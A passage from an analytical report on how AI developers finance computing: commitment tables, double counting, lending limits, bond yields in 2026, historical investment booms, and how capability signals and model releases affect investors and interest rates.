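| OpenAI, all compute | About $1.4 trillion (November 2025) | About $610 billion in four contracts (November 2025) | About $50 billion (expected for 2026) | About 4% |
| OpenAI, plan for 2026–2030 | $856 billion (July 2026) | Unknown | The same $50 billion | About 6% |
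| Anthropic, purchases and leases | $900.9 billion (10 November 2026) | About $682 billion (2 November 2026) | Unknown; $70.7 billion due by September 2027 | Unknown |
| SpaceX, two campuses | Over $74 billion (November 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon's first investment in Anthropic | Up to $4 billion (September 2023) | Unknown | $4 billion (March 2024) | 100% |
| OpenAI's round led by SoftBank | $40 billion (March 2025) | $40 billion (October 2025) | $40 billion (December 2025) | 100% |
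| Nvidia's letter to OpenAI | Up to $100 billion (September 2025) | $0 | $0 under the letter | 0% |
| OpenAI's 2026 round | $122 billion (March 2026) | $87 billion, plus $35 billion with conditions (March 2026) | Up to $87 billion (October 2026) | Up to 71% |
| Amazon's new investment in Anthropic | Up to $25 billion (April 2026) | Unknown | $5 billion (June 2026) | 20% |

The figure for OpenAI's 2026 round assumes that SoftBank paid its instalments on time and that Amazon has not yet paid the conditional part.

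### How totals become too large

The most common mistake is to count the same dollar several times. For example, lenders committed $34.5 billion for Anthropic's lease of Google chips, and Cape Fear Advisors found parts of this deal in the filings of four other companies. Someone collecting headlines could add the $34.5 billion of debt, a chip purchase of roughly the same size, about $41 billion of rent over five years and Broadcom's guarantee on $30 billion, and get about $140 billion, four times the price of the machines. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, describe a $63 billion package that Broadcom arranged in October to supply Anthropic with Broadcom chips. If that package includes any of the earlier debt, adding the two would count that debt twice.

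Equity investments can also lead to the same money being counted more than once. When Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic, which spends it on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon uses that revenue to buy chips, the $5 billion can appear as an investment, a cloud contract and capital expenditure. Counting only the chip purchases avoids this.

Readers also mistake multi-year totals for yearly sums. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion commitment is a total; as a yearly sum, it would be almost twice the combined 2026 spending planned by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Landlords' backlogs are especially misleading because they can include twenty years of rent on buildings that don't exist yet. Cape Fear Advisors report that SB Energy has a backlog of about $439 billion but expects to earn only about $1 billion of it, or 0.2%, within 24 months. In its filing, SB Energy describes the backlog as "a hypothetical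 estimate". Nscale, a British neocloud, had contracts worth $103.4 billion at the end of August, of which $2.6 billion were active. Its revenue in 2025 was $33 million.

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, for a maximum of $45 billion. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion, or 8% of that maximum, is firmly committed at any time.

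### Money paid without an announcement

Adding up headlines can also give too low a total. About half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter went to short-term computing, which did not come from the large multi-year deals that make the news. Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without a fixed price, and Radar Digital notes that this amount is not part of the $895.4 billion.

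Suppliers sometimes keep a customer's name secret. In September 2025, Broadcom told investors it had a $10 billion order for AI systems from an unnamed customer. It revealed in December that the customer was Anthropic, which had since ordered another $11 billion worth.

The largest omission from a list of announced deals is companies that train on their own machines. Google DeepMind needs no public contract to use chips that Alphabet has bought, so its training budget is somewhere inside Alphabet's $51.4 billion of quarterly capital expenditure. Such a list would make Google look like a much smaller spender on training than OpenAI, which may well be wrong.

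### How much arrives within one or two years

Three of the investment pledges in the table are more than a year old. Amazon paid its $4 billion within six months, and SoftBank and its partners paid their $40 billion within nine. Nvidia paid nothing under its letter of intent. Investors therefore paid two of the three pledges in full within a year, but only 31% of the total dollars pledged. If Nvidia has paid the $30 billion that replaced its letter, counting that money raises the share to 51%.

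Only Amazon's pledge is more than two years old. Microsoft's promises to OpenAI, which total $13 billion, are a rough second case. Microsoft made the last of them in January 2023 and had paid $11.6 billion, or about 89% of the total, by September 2025, two years and eight months later.

Commitments to buy computing are paid out much more slowly, mostly because the contracts are long. OpenAI will have paid about 4% of its $1.4 trillion commitment after roughly a year. Anthropic is due to pay about 8% of its $900.9 billion in the first year and, if payments are even from October 2027 to the end of 2030, about 21% within two years. A developer can have paid a low share of the total and still be keeping its promises. A fairer test would compare what it has paid with what was due by that date, but OpenAI has not published a yearly payment schedule.

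These cases are too few to support a general rate. Including one letter of intent lowers the share of pledged dollars paid within a year from 100% to 31%, so any average mostly reflects which pledges are on the list. It makes more sense to treat each kind of commitment separately. Investors have usually paid binding pledges within about a year, except for any part that depends on conditions, while a non-binding letter may bring in nothing. For purchase contracts, the sum due in the next twelve months is a far better guide than the total.

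Binding pledges have a good record of being paid, but that record comes from famous companies whose valuations were rising. SoftBank had a strong reason to finish paying for OpenAI shares at a $300 billion valuation because other investors would have paid more. If the valuation had halved, SoftBank might have tried harder to get out of the deal.

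## Where lenders and investors reach their limits

Investors have usually paid what they promised in binding contracts, but they can promise only so much in one year. The size of the stock and bond markets is a poor guide to how fast a developer could raise money, because investors have already put nearly all of that wealth into something else. US listed shares were worth $83.1 trillion at the end of 2025 and investment-grade corporate bonds came to $8.3 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's May 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. The $495 billion of assets needed for a tenfold rise in one developer's $20 billion training budget is about 0.5% of those two markets combined.

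### Existing wealth and new money

One investor can easily sell shares in a food company to buy a new Meta bond, as long as somebody else buys the shares. Investors as a group cannot raise money by selling to each other, so they can pay for new data centres only with money that isn't already invested, such as new savings, interest, dividends and repayments of old loans.

The US market for investment-grade bonds grew by only 2.9% in 2025, or about $233 billion. In 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and Microsoft sold about $208 billion of dollar bonds, nearly as much as the whole market grew in 2025. Investors could absorb these bonds partly because many of them reinvest the interest on bonds they already hold. At an assumed average rate of 4.5%, $8.3 trillion of bonds pays about $370 billion of interest a year.

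Rising share prices further widen the gap between wealth and new money. The value of US listed shares rose by 17.6% in 2025, or about $12.4 trillion, but almost all of that came from higher prices. Higher prices let a developer raise more money for the same stake, as Anthropic did, but the buyers still have to supply the cash.

Some investors also have less cash than their total assets suggest. Several business development companies, which lend mainly to smaller firms, limited withdrawals in 2026 after many of their investors asked for their money back. Money that a fund has to repay to its investors cannot go into a new data-centre loan.

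### How much of one borrower an investor may hold

Most large investors have to spread their money across many borrowers. The caps on how much they can put into any one borrower come from laws, contracts, or the index a fund follows.

| Investor | Limit on one borrower |
|---|---|
| US fund that calls itself "diversified" | At most 5% each, for three-quarters of the fund's assets |
| European retail fund (UCITS) | 5%, or up to 10% if all holdings above 5% add up to no more than 40% |
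| Insurer based in New York | 10% of its assets |
| US national bank | Loans worth 15% of its capital, plus 10% against collateral that is easy to sell |
| Fund that follows a capped high-yield index | About 2%, the usual cap in such indexes |

The legal caps would let the hyperscalers borrow much more. If every holder of US investment-grade bonds put 5% of those holdings into Amazon's bonds, Amazon would owe them $414 billion. Its total debt, including bank loans and foreign bonds, was a little over $225 billion in June. But many fund managers set tighter limits of their own, and at 3% the maximum would be $249 billion.

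Neoclouds would reach a cap much sooner. The US market for high-yield and unrated corporate bonds is only $1.8 trillion, so if every holder limited each company to 2% of its holdings, one company could owe them about $35 billion. That would pay for less than one gigawatt of data centre capacity, at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt.

Sector caps restrict funds less than they seem to. A US fund can put more than a quarter of its assets into one industry only if it has told its investors that it will. But the usual classification of listed companies puts Amazon in retail, Alphabet and Meta in communications, and Microsoft and Oracle in information technology, so a fund could invest heavily in all five without breaching the limit.

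Special-purpose vehicles weaken the caps further. Meta and the vehicle that owns most of Hyperion are legally separate borrowers, so an investor can fill its limit for Meta's bonds and then buy the vehicle's bonds too. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* points out that an institution that owns technology shares, infrastructure funds, private credit and real-estate debt may consider itself diversified, even though all of them depend on future demand for AI. An investor that adds up these exposures may find it already has too much riding on AI and stop buying, even though it has broken no rule.

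Banks already have to do some of this adding up, because under US lending limits, loans to separate companies can count as one loan if the same income would repay them. This matters for Oracle, whose rent payments support loans to several landlords. In January 2026 the investment bank TD Cowen reported that some US banks had pulled back from lending to Oracle-linked data centres. A landlord whose banks pull back has to find other lenders or another tenant, even if Oracle can pay the rent.

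### Capital rules and credit ratings

Banks and insurers must finance part of what they own with their shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or policyholders suffer. The amount depends on the type of asset:

capital needed = amount lent × risk weight × required ratio

The standard US rules have long given ordinary corporate loans a risk weight of 100%. At a required capital ratio of 11%, typical of a very large bank, an extra $100 billion of loans would need $11 billion of capital. JPMorgan Chase alone earned more than that in every quarter of 2025. Capital rules are therefore unlikely to stop the biggest banks from lending more to AI companies. Limits on lending to a single borrower, and the banks' own caution, would probably stop them first.

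The credit rating matters more to life insurers. Before adjustments, US rules require them to hold about $6.6 million of capital for each $1 billion of bonds rated A+, like Hyperion's, and about $45 million for each $1 billion rated BB, just below investment grade. A downgrade from A+ to BB would multiply the required capital by about seven, so insurers buy few low-rated bonds, even those that pay high interest.

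Small downgrades within investment grade matter much less. If S&P lowered Meta's rating, most of Meta's lenders could keep its bonds. But a fall from BBB− to BB+ would force many investment-grade funds to sell. If a company with $100 billion of bonds lost its investment-grade rating, its bonds would make up about 5% of the enlarged high-yield market. Funds that cap each issuer at 2% of their holdings could together hold only about $37 billion of those bonds, and the price would have to fall until other investors bought the rest.

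Investors don't rely on ratings alone. Lichtenberg reports that the ECB found spreads on hyperscalers' bonds had widened relative to those on other corporate bonds, and that its list of similarities with 2008 includes ratings the market may not believe. The ratings could also fall if companies' off-balance-sheet commitments become recorded debt.

### Competition from governments

Governments sell bonds to many of the same investors. US Treasury debt in the market grew by 6.9% in 2025, or about $1.9 trillion, more than eight times the growth in investment-grade corporate bonds. Banks don't have to hold capital against the credit risk of Treasuries, and investors can sell Treasuries within minutes, so a company has to offer higher interest to compete.

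AI companies now borrow enough to compete with some governments for bond investors' money. 董 reports Bloomberg's finding that Amazon was the world's fourth-largest bond issuer in 2026, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy and ahead of France and Britain. The ranking must leave out bonds that governments sell at auction, because France's auctions raise about three times as much each year as Amazon borrows. Cloud companies and data-centre developers also accounted for about a third of the growth in worldwide bond sales, which reached a record $6.61 trillion by late October.

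So far, AI borrowing seems to have done little harm to governments. American technology companies were behind almost 10% of new euro-area bond issuance and might raise everybody's borrowing costs, according to an ECB blog post in August (summarised by 金融界). In November, the ECB's president told the European Parliament that the bank had found no significant effect on government yields and only small, temporary effects on similar companies (Lagarde, 2026). The hyperscalers' own borrowing costs had risen in dollars and euros.

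Government borrowing probably affects AI companies more. The ECB attributes the considerable rise in long-term yields to inflation and worries about public finances, and central banks have been raising interest rates. AI may also be pushing up rates in the long run. Johanna Chua, an economist at Citi, argues that AI's demand for capital is raising the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

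### What money cost in 2026

The interest rate on an AI company's bond has three parts:

yield = government bond yield + average credit spread + premium for this borrower

The first part, the Treasury yield, rose a lot in 2026, and by late October some US Treasury yields were at their highest since 2002. The second part, the average investment-grade spread, hardly moved. Brill put it at just under 0.8 percentage points at the end of November. According to Yicai's account of the Federal Reserve's November report, investment-grade spreads had changed little, while high-yield spreads had widened slightly. The AI-specific pressure is therefore almost all in the third part.

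Meta's bonds show how general interest rates and investors' doubts can both raise a company's borrowing costs. In October 2025 Meta sold twenty-year bonds at 5.5%, about 0.9 points above Treasuries. A year later it paid 7.35% for the same length, an increase of 1.85 points. Microsoft, which has a top credit rating, paid 6.15% at about the same time. If Microsoft's spread over Treasuries was between 0.5 and 0.8 points, the government yield was between 5.35% and 5.65%, up 0.7 to 1.0 points in a year. Meta's spread would then have roughly doubled, to between 1.7 and 2.0 points, and general interest rates and investors' doubts about Meta would each explain about half of the increase in its yield. Oracle paid 2.5 points more than Microsoft for the same length, and general interest rates cannot explain any of that difference.

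Part of the cost of a large bond sale is the new-issue concession, the extra yield a new bond offers over the borrower's existing ones. If Meta's old bonds yielded 7.20% and it had to offer 7.35% on new ones, the concession would be 0.15 points, or $37.5 million a year on $25 billion. Meta can afford that, but investors can sell the old bonds to buy the new ones, which lowers the old bonds' price until their yield is about the same. The next sale starts from that higher yield. Frequent sales can therefore keep raising a company's borrowing costs, which fits what Lagarde describes.

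Lenders can also insure against default with a credit default swap, in which they pay a yearly fee and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. In December 2025, the yearly fee for a five-year swap on Oracle's debt was roughly 1.5% of the amount insured, the highest since the financial crisis of 2008–09. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, that fee would imply a yearly default risk of at most 2.5% (1.5% divided by 0.6). The true risk is probably lower, because sellers also charge for uncertainty. The cost of insuring Oracle's and Meta's debt rose sharply in October 2026.

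CoreWeave set off much of the trouble that month. Investors worried about the company's debt sold its bonds, and the selling spread to other borrowers. Furman reports a 15% yield on its unsecured bonds, which implies a large loss for earlier buyers. At that yield, a bond that pays 9% interest and has four years left would sell for about 83 cents on the dollar. High oil prices, the conflict in the Middle East and a fall in French government bonds also contributed to the trouble by making investors more nervous.

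Data-centre projects also had to pay more to borrow. Some of their investment-grade bonds yielded up to 7.2%, compared with 6.58% for Hyperion's a year earlier. This rise is smaller than the estimated rise in government yields, so it is weak evidence that investors doubted such projects. But the 7.2% may come from a project with a better tenant or a shorter loan, in which case the comparison understates the increase.

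But the October sell-off did not stop lending. Within days, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet made the large bond sales described earlier. A portfolio manager at RBC Global Asset Management called the difficulties short-term problems in absorbing so many bonds. Investors have mostly responded by asking for better terms. Brill writes that they want faster repayment, stronger leases, more collateral and finished buildings instead of construction sites. He is also holding back some of his own fund's money because he expects prices to improve for buyers.

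A lender's other terms can matter more than the interest rate. Raising the rate on a five-year loan from 6% to 8% would add only about $1.4 billion a year to the cost of the $110 billion of assets needed to triple a training budget. A developer that expects much more revenue from a better model would pay that. But if lenders refuse to finance a building before it is finished, someone has to find the whole construction cost elsewhere.

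### The banks' trillion dollars

The Federal Reserve found in November that the largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, AI-related vehicles, private-credit funds and utilities. That is about equal to the core capital of the eight largest US banks. The banks could survive a 5% loss on this exposure, which would be $50 billion, or about 5% of that capital. The risks also vary widely, since a loan to Amazon is much safer than a loan to an unfinished data centre with a weak tenant. EconoTimes reports that the Federal Reserve still considers the banking system sound.

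Banks can also lose money through the private-credit funds they lend to. The ECB sees a similar risk for European banks, which have little direct exposure but strong links with other financial firms.

People in finance increasingly see AI as a threat to financial stability. In September and October, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms about threats to stability over the next 12 to 18 months. Twenty of them, or 87%, named AI, up from 50% of 20 contacts in the spring and 30% in autumn 2025. The next most common answer, named by 52%, was a broad fall in the prices of risky assets.

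The survey is small, and it measures fear rather than willingness to lend. A contact who considers AI the biggest risk to the financial system might still buy Alphabet's bonds. Contacts also worried about overvalued shares, and some worried about cyberattacks that use AI. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, was calmer in August. He told Reuters that companies with high earnings were managing the extra borrowing, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026).

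### Railways and telecoms

Earlier investment booms give some idea of how much of a country's income can go into one technology and how such booms end.

| | British railways, 1840s | US telecoms, 1990s | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest yearly investment | About 7% of GDP, in 1847 | About 1.2% of GDP, in 2000 | About 2.4% of US GDP in 2026, still rising |
| Years to reach it | About four | About four | Three so far, counting from 2023 |
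| What stopped the money | Shareholders could not pay further instalments, and credit became scarce | Share prices fell, and bond investors and banks stopped lending | Nothing yet |

The AI figure divides the five hyperscalers' expected capital expenditure of $777 billion by a US GDP of about $32 trillion. Some of that spending is abroad or on things other than AI. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 75% of the hyperscalers' spending goes on AI, which would reduce the share from about 2.4% to 1.8%. Both figures are above the telecom peak. The Federal Reserve says only that AI investment may soon overtake the 1990s cycle, probably because it counts more of the spending in that boom or less of today's.

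British railway companies sold shares for a small deposit and then called for the rest in instalments as they built. Share prices peaked in 1845, but investment kept rising for two more years because shareholders were legally bound to pay. By 1847 the calls had become too large for many shareholders. Britain also had to pay for imported grain after bad harvests, the Bank of England raised interest rates, and a financial crisis followed that October. By 1850 investment had fallen by more than half, and companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had approved.

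US telecom companies lost their funding faster, because many needed new loans to cover construction and operating losses. After share prices peaked in March 2000, lenders, including suppliers such as Lucent, withdrew. Investment fell by roughly half by 2003.

Hyperscalers depend much less on new money. On the earlier estimate, the five companies' capital expenditure exceeds their operating cash flow by about $30 billion a quarter, or 13% of what they spend. If lenders stopped lending, the group could still pay for most of its investment, as long as it cut dividends and share buybacks. OpenAI, CoreWeave and landlords such as SB Energy are more like the telecom companies, because they need outside money to carry out their plans.

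The railway boom suggests that a rich economy can invest far more in one technology than the United States now invests in AI, but only for a few years. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the AI buildout could need 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, which is about half the railway peak but would last much longer.

### How much more investors could supply in a year

The table shows estimates of how much more investors could provide over twelve months than they did in 2026. Each estimate is the size of a market multiplied by a guess at the share its investors would move into AI.

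| Source | Size | Extra at today's prices | Extra at clearly higher prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of investment-grade bonds | $8.3 trillion | 2%: $166 billion | 4%: $331 billion |
| Holders of high-yield bonds and leveraged loans | $3.3 trillion | 1%: $33 billion | 4%: $133 billion |
| Holders of US Treasuries | $30.1 trillion | None | 0.5%: $150 billion |
| Largest US banks (existing exposure) | $1 trillion | 5%: $50 billion | 15%: $150 billion |
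| Holders of US shares | $83.1 trillion | 0.2%: $166 billion | 0.5%: $415 billion |
| **Total** | | **about $415 billion** | **about $1.2 trillion** |

"Clearly higher prices" means that AI borrowers pay interest rates about two percentage points higher than now and developers sell shares for about a quarter less than recent prices. Treasury holders supply nothing in the cheaper case because those willing to switch at today's yields have already done so.

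The shares are guesses, but figures from 2026 give them some basis. Debt related to advanced computing reached $680 billion in ten months, or about 8% of the investment-grade market, so another 2% of the market would increase that debt by about a quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX raised, sought or received promises of about $410 billion of equity, or 0.5% of the value of US stocks. The equity guesses would add 40% to that amount at today's prices and double it at higher prices. If all the guesses are too high or too low by half, the totals range from $0.2 trillion to $0.6 trillion at today's prices and from $0.6 trillion to $1.8 trillion at higher prices. Sovereign funds, foreign bond markets and most private credit would add to these totals.

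At today's prices, investors could easily finance the $110 billion of assets one developer would need to triple its training budget, and the same amount for each of two rivals. A tenfold increase at one developer would take $495 billion, slightly more than the estimated total investors could supply at those prices. Two developers could each raise that much only at clearly higher prices, and three could not.

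Existing plans also need a lot of outside money. West (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that Morgan Stanley expected big technology companies to spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and to generate only half of that in cash. In a newer forecast, Bloomberg's analysts expect hyperscalers and neoclouds to spend almost $4.5 trillion over the next three years. If cash covered half of that too, investors would have to supply about $750 billion a year, so they would need to keep lending at roughly the pace of 2026 just to fund what companies already intend to build.

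St. Amant and colleagues at Microsoft write that investors' capacity for risk has "potentially reached its limits", but they do not measure it. In August Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's deals that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. The November bond sales and Anthropic's listing support Epoch AI's view for the strongest companies, while CoreWeave's bonds and SB Energy's postponed listing suggest that weaker ones have less room to raise money. BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) found in January that share prices had risen far beyond what debt markets implied about the same companies. If shareholders came to agree with lenders, the amounts in the table's equity rows would fall first, and lenders would then want more protection because there would be less equity beneath their loans.

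## How a sign of greater AI capability moves investors

A capability signal is evidence that AI systems can do, or soon will do, much more valuable work than investors had assumed. Investors who believe the evidence may supply more money without asking for better terms. This matters most for the largest budget increases because, on the estimates so far, three developers could not each increase a $20 billion training budget tenfold, even if they paid clearly more for capital.

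### Proofs, customers and private demonstrations

Investors value a company by the cash they expect it to produce. Wang and Chen give the standard formula:

value = FCF₁/(1 + r) + … + FCF_T/(1 + r)^T + TV/(1 + r)^T

FCF is each year's free cash flow, r is the yearly return investors require, and TV is what the company will be worth after T years.

A scientific or benchmark result, such as the proof of an old conjecture or a record score on a coding test, mainly raises investors' estimates of terminal value. The result makes it more likely that AI will one day do a large share of skilled work, but it brings in no cash and doesn't show which company will earn the profits. The present value of distant profits depends heavily on the annual return investors require. A company that will be worth $1 trillion in ten years is worth $386 billion today if they require 10%, and $247 billion if they require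 15%.

Paying customers raise a developer's free cash flow in the next few years. Revenue is also hard to fake for long, and the developer can show lenders its customer contracts. But revenue is a late sign of greater capability, because customers have to try a model before they pay much for it.

A developer can also show evidence of greater capability privately to a few investors. OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Microsoft's leaders in 2022, and Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment in January 2023, two months before the public could use the model. By then, ChatGPT's popularity had given Microsoft a second reason to invest. Private evidence can bring in money quickly, but only a handful of investors can write such large cheques. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no product, raised $2 billion in April 2025, far less than Anthropic raised once it could point to revenue.

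Listed companies have less freedom to show unreleased models to selected investors. US rules require them to publish any important information they give such investors, unless the investors agree to keep it secret. Investors who agree generally can't trade the shares until the information is public. OpenAI can still show an unreleased model to a fund considering a private round, but Anthropic has had to be more careful since November 2026.

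### What shareholders and lenders gain

Suppose a training project costs $10 billion, and its result has a 90% chance of being worth $4 billion and a 10% chance of being worth $200 billion. The table compares shareholders who pay the whole cost with lenders who lend it for a year at 10% interest.

| | Shareholders expect | Lenders expect |
|---|---|---|
| Before any signal | $23.6 billion | $4.7 billion |
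| A scientific result doubles the chance of success to 20% | $43.2 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Customer contracts raise the bad outcome to $10 billion | $29.0 billion | $10.1 billion |

Shareholders would fund this project without any signal, because they keep all $200 billion if it succeeds. Lenders get at most $11 billion, so doubling the chance of success adds only $0.7 billion to their expected repayment. To break even before any signal, they would need to receive $64 billion if the project succeeds, which is too much for a loan. Customer contracts help lenders far more, because they increase what lenders get back if the project fails.

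A scientific result can still increase lending indirectly, but only after it persuades shareholders to invest. If shareholders pay $7 billion of the cost, lenders can provide the other $3 billion and be repaid with interest even in the bad case.

### Anthropic's valuation and its revenue

Anthropic's valuation rose 2.5-fold, from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May. Its run-rate revenue rose 3.4-fold, from $14 billion to $47 billion.

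| Date in 2026 | Run-rate revenue | Valuation | Valuation / revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $14 billion | $380 billion | 27 |
| May | $47 billion | $965 billion | 21 |
| November | $81 billion (end of October) | $1.5 trillion | 19 |

The October revenue figure comes from an analyst's forecast in 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026). The November valuation includes share options and other claims, as private valuations usually do.

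Revenue growth therefore accounts for the whole rise in Anthropic's valuation between February and May. If investors had kept paying 27 times revenue, the company would have been worth almost $1.3 trillion in May. Investors may still have considered capability, since customers were paying for better models. They also knew that Anthropic had a stronger model in reserve. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* notes that its most powerful model, Mythos, was not yet widely available and that the company was discussing the model's hacking abilities with the White House.

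The ratio probably fell because growth slowed. Run-rate revenue grew by about 40% a month between the February and May rounds, then by about 11% a month until the end of October. In August, Anthropic was on course for revenue of $65 billion a year, according to Kahn (2026). In October, The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* reported that slower growth would probably limit the company's valuation at its listing. Anthropic still listed at a much higher valuation than in May, but a PitchBook analyst quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) thought its growth plan was by then "largely priced in". Customer demand can move investors quickly, but a developer has to keep beating forecasts to repeat the effect.

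### DeepSeek and Nvidia

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a free model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. A week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting its market value by about $590 billion. Many investors feared that developers would now need fewer chips.

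Spending plans rose instead. Eight days after the fall, Alphabet forecast about $75 billion in capital expenditure for 2025, up from about $52 billion in 2024, and it eventually spent about $91 billion. In April, Meta raised its 2025 forecast from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion. Nvidia's shares reached a new high in June.

Cheaper training can increase spending on chips, because each dollar then buys a better model. But companies had ordered many of the chips before R1 came out, so the case doesn't prove that DeepSeek raised their budgets. It does show that a fall in a supplier's share price is a poor guide to what its customers will spend. Investors can also react slowly to technical evidence, as DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month before the fall.

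### Famous proofs and dearer credit

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. Over the same months, CoreWeave's bond prices fell, and Meta and Oracle had to pay much more to borrow.

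Rising interest rates make it hard to tell whether investors care about scientific results. The proofs may have raised expected payoffs while higher rates reduced what those payoffs were worth. Raising the required return from 10% to 11% cuts today's value of a payoff ten years away by about 9%. The rise in general interest rates accounts for about half of the increase in Meta's borrowing cost over the year. 董 reports that in October the head of the International Monetary Fund was urging central banks to keep policy tight against inflation.

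Lenders also had little reason to respond. A proof about prime numbers does not help CoreWeave's customers pay their bills, and the companies with the best mathematical models were not the ones whose bonds fell most. Shareholders were divided. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 share index fell 3.1% in November and the Nasdaq index 3.8%, their worst November since 2008, and lists doubts about the returns on AI investment among the causes. Yet other investors paid $93.5 billion for shares in Anthropic's listing that month. At most, the episode supports the conclusion that the proofs were too weak a signal to outweigh everything else within three months.

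### One jump, several explanations

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% to $106.45, just after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training its next model. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's market value in a day. 정 reports the view that investors trusted Anthropic more for being careful, and adds that some were probably buying cheaply after the price fell below the $83 at which the shares were first sold. 金融界 cites rumours of strong revenue in November.

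Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, puts more weight on rumours that Anthropic's AI had found a way to break encryption. Other share prices that day support this explanation. The security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose by 11.9% and 10.1%, which neither a training delay nor Anthropic's sales would explain. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and kept the methods secret. If the rumours did move the price, private evidence can reach investors before a company publishes anything, and it can be garbled, as it was in early reports about newer encryption standards that the weaknesses turned out not to affect.

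Anthropic raised no money from the jump because it had sold the shares in its November offering ten days earlier, for $93.5 billion. At $106.45 each, those shares would have raised $120 billion.

### Whether good news about AI raises interest rates

A strong enough signal could make all capital more expensive. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that people who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. Borrowers then have to offer more interest to attract savings. A simple version of the argument is

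real interest rate = ρ + θ × g + d

where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, θ measures how much they dislike having less in one year than in another, and d is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 11%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add another five points. Since 30- to 50-year real rates were low in 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI (AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did) was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

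Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested what happens to US government bonds when new evidence arrives. The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Its main equation is

Δy_t = Σ_τ Σ_j α_j × 1{t = τ + j} + ε_t

Δy_t is the change in a bond's yield on day t, τ is a release date, and j runs from 30 trading days before a release to 30 after. 1{t = τ + j} equals one if day t is j days from a release and zero otherwise, so α_j is the average change on that day, and ε_t is everything else that moves yields. The sum of the α values is the total change around a release.

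Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation on 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on each side, and after correcting for testing many bonds at once, the p-value was 0.039, meaning that chance alone would produce a change this large about 4% of the time. With the 30-day window, the p-value was 0.13, which is weak evidence.

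Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, moved their expected date for general AI closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the date moved closer (p = 0.007 for the shorter window). Yields on highly rated corporate bonds fell too. Nvidia shares and the S&P 500 did about as well around releases as around random dates. But Nvidia's shares often move 3% in a day, so the test could easily miss an effect of several per cent.

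These results are the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies. On the simplest reading, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, which is surprising for good news about technology. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including that AI may enrich people who save most of their gains, partly in bonds, or that it may improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer.

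*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that there is a general effect. It adds open models, which anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the 24 closed releases and rose by about as much around the 23 open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that moved them later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's most striking result. The two studies use different models and dates, and neither has enough releases to settle the matter.

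The economist Caleb Maresca has built a model in which AI lowers interest rates even as it speeds up growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports that in the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return that shareholders require rises from 6% to over 20%. Governments could then borrow cheaply, but selling shares would be an expensive way for a developer to raise money. AI companies might be an exception, because people who fear losing their jobs to AI could buy AI shares as insurance.

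For training budgets, the measured effects are tiny. A fall of 0.1 points saves $110 million a year on the $110 billion of assets needed to triple a $20 billion budget. Even the large rise that Chow and colleagues describe would have a limited effect, because chips don't last long. If the owner's required return rose from 10% to 18%, the yearly rent on those assets would rise from $40 billion to about $46 billion. A developer that expected the economy to grow by 10% a year would probably pay the higher rent. The rise would affect power plants and buildings more, because they take decades to pay for themselves.

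### Three models of how spending responds

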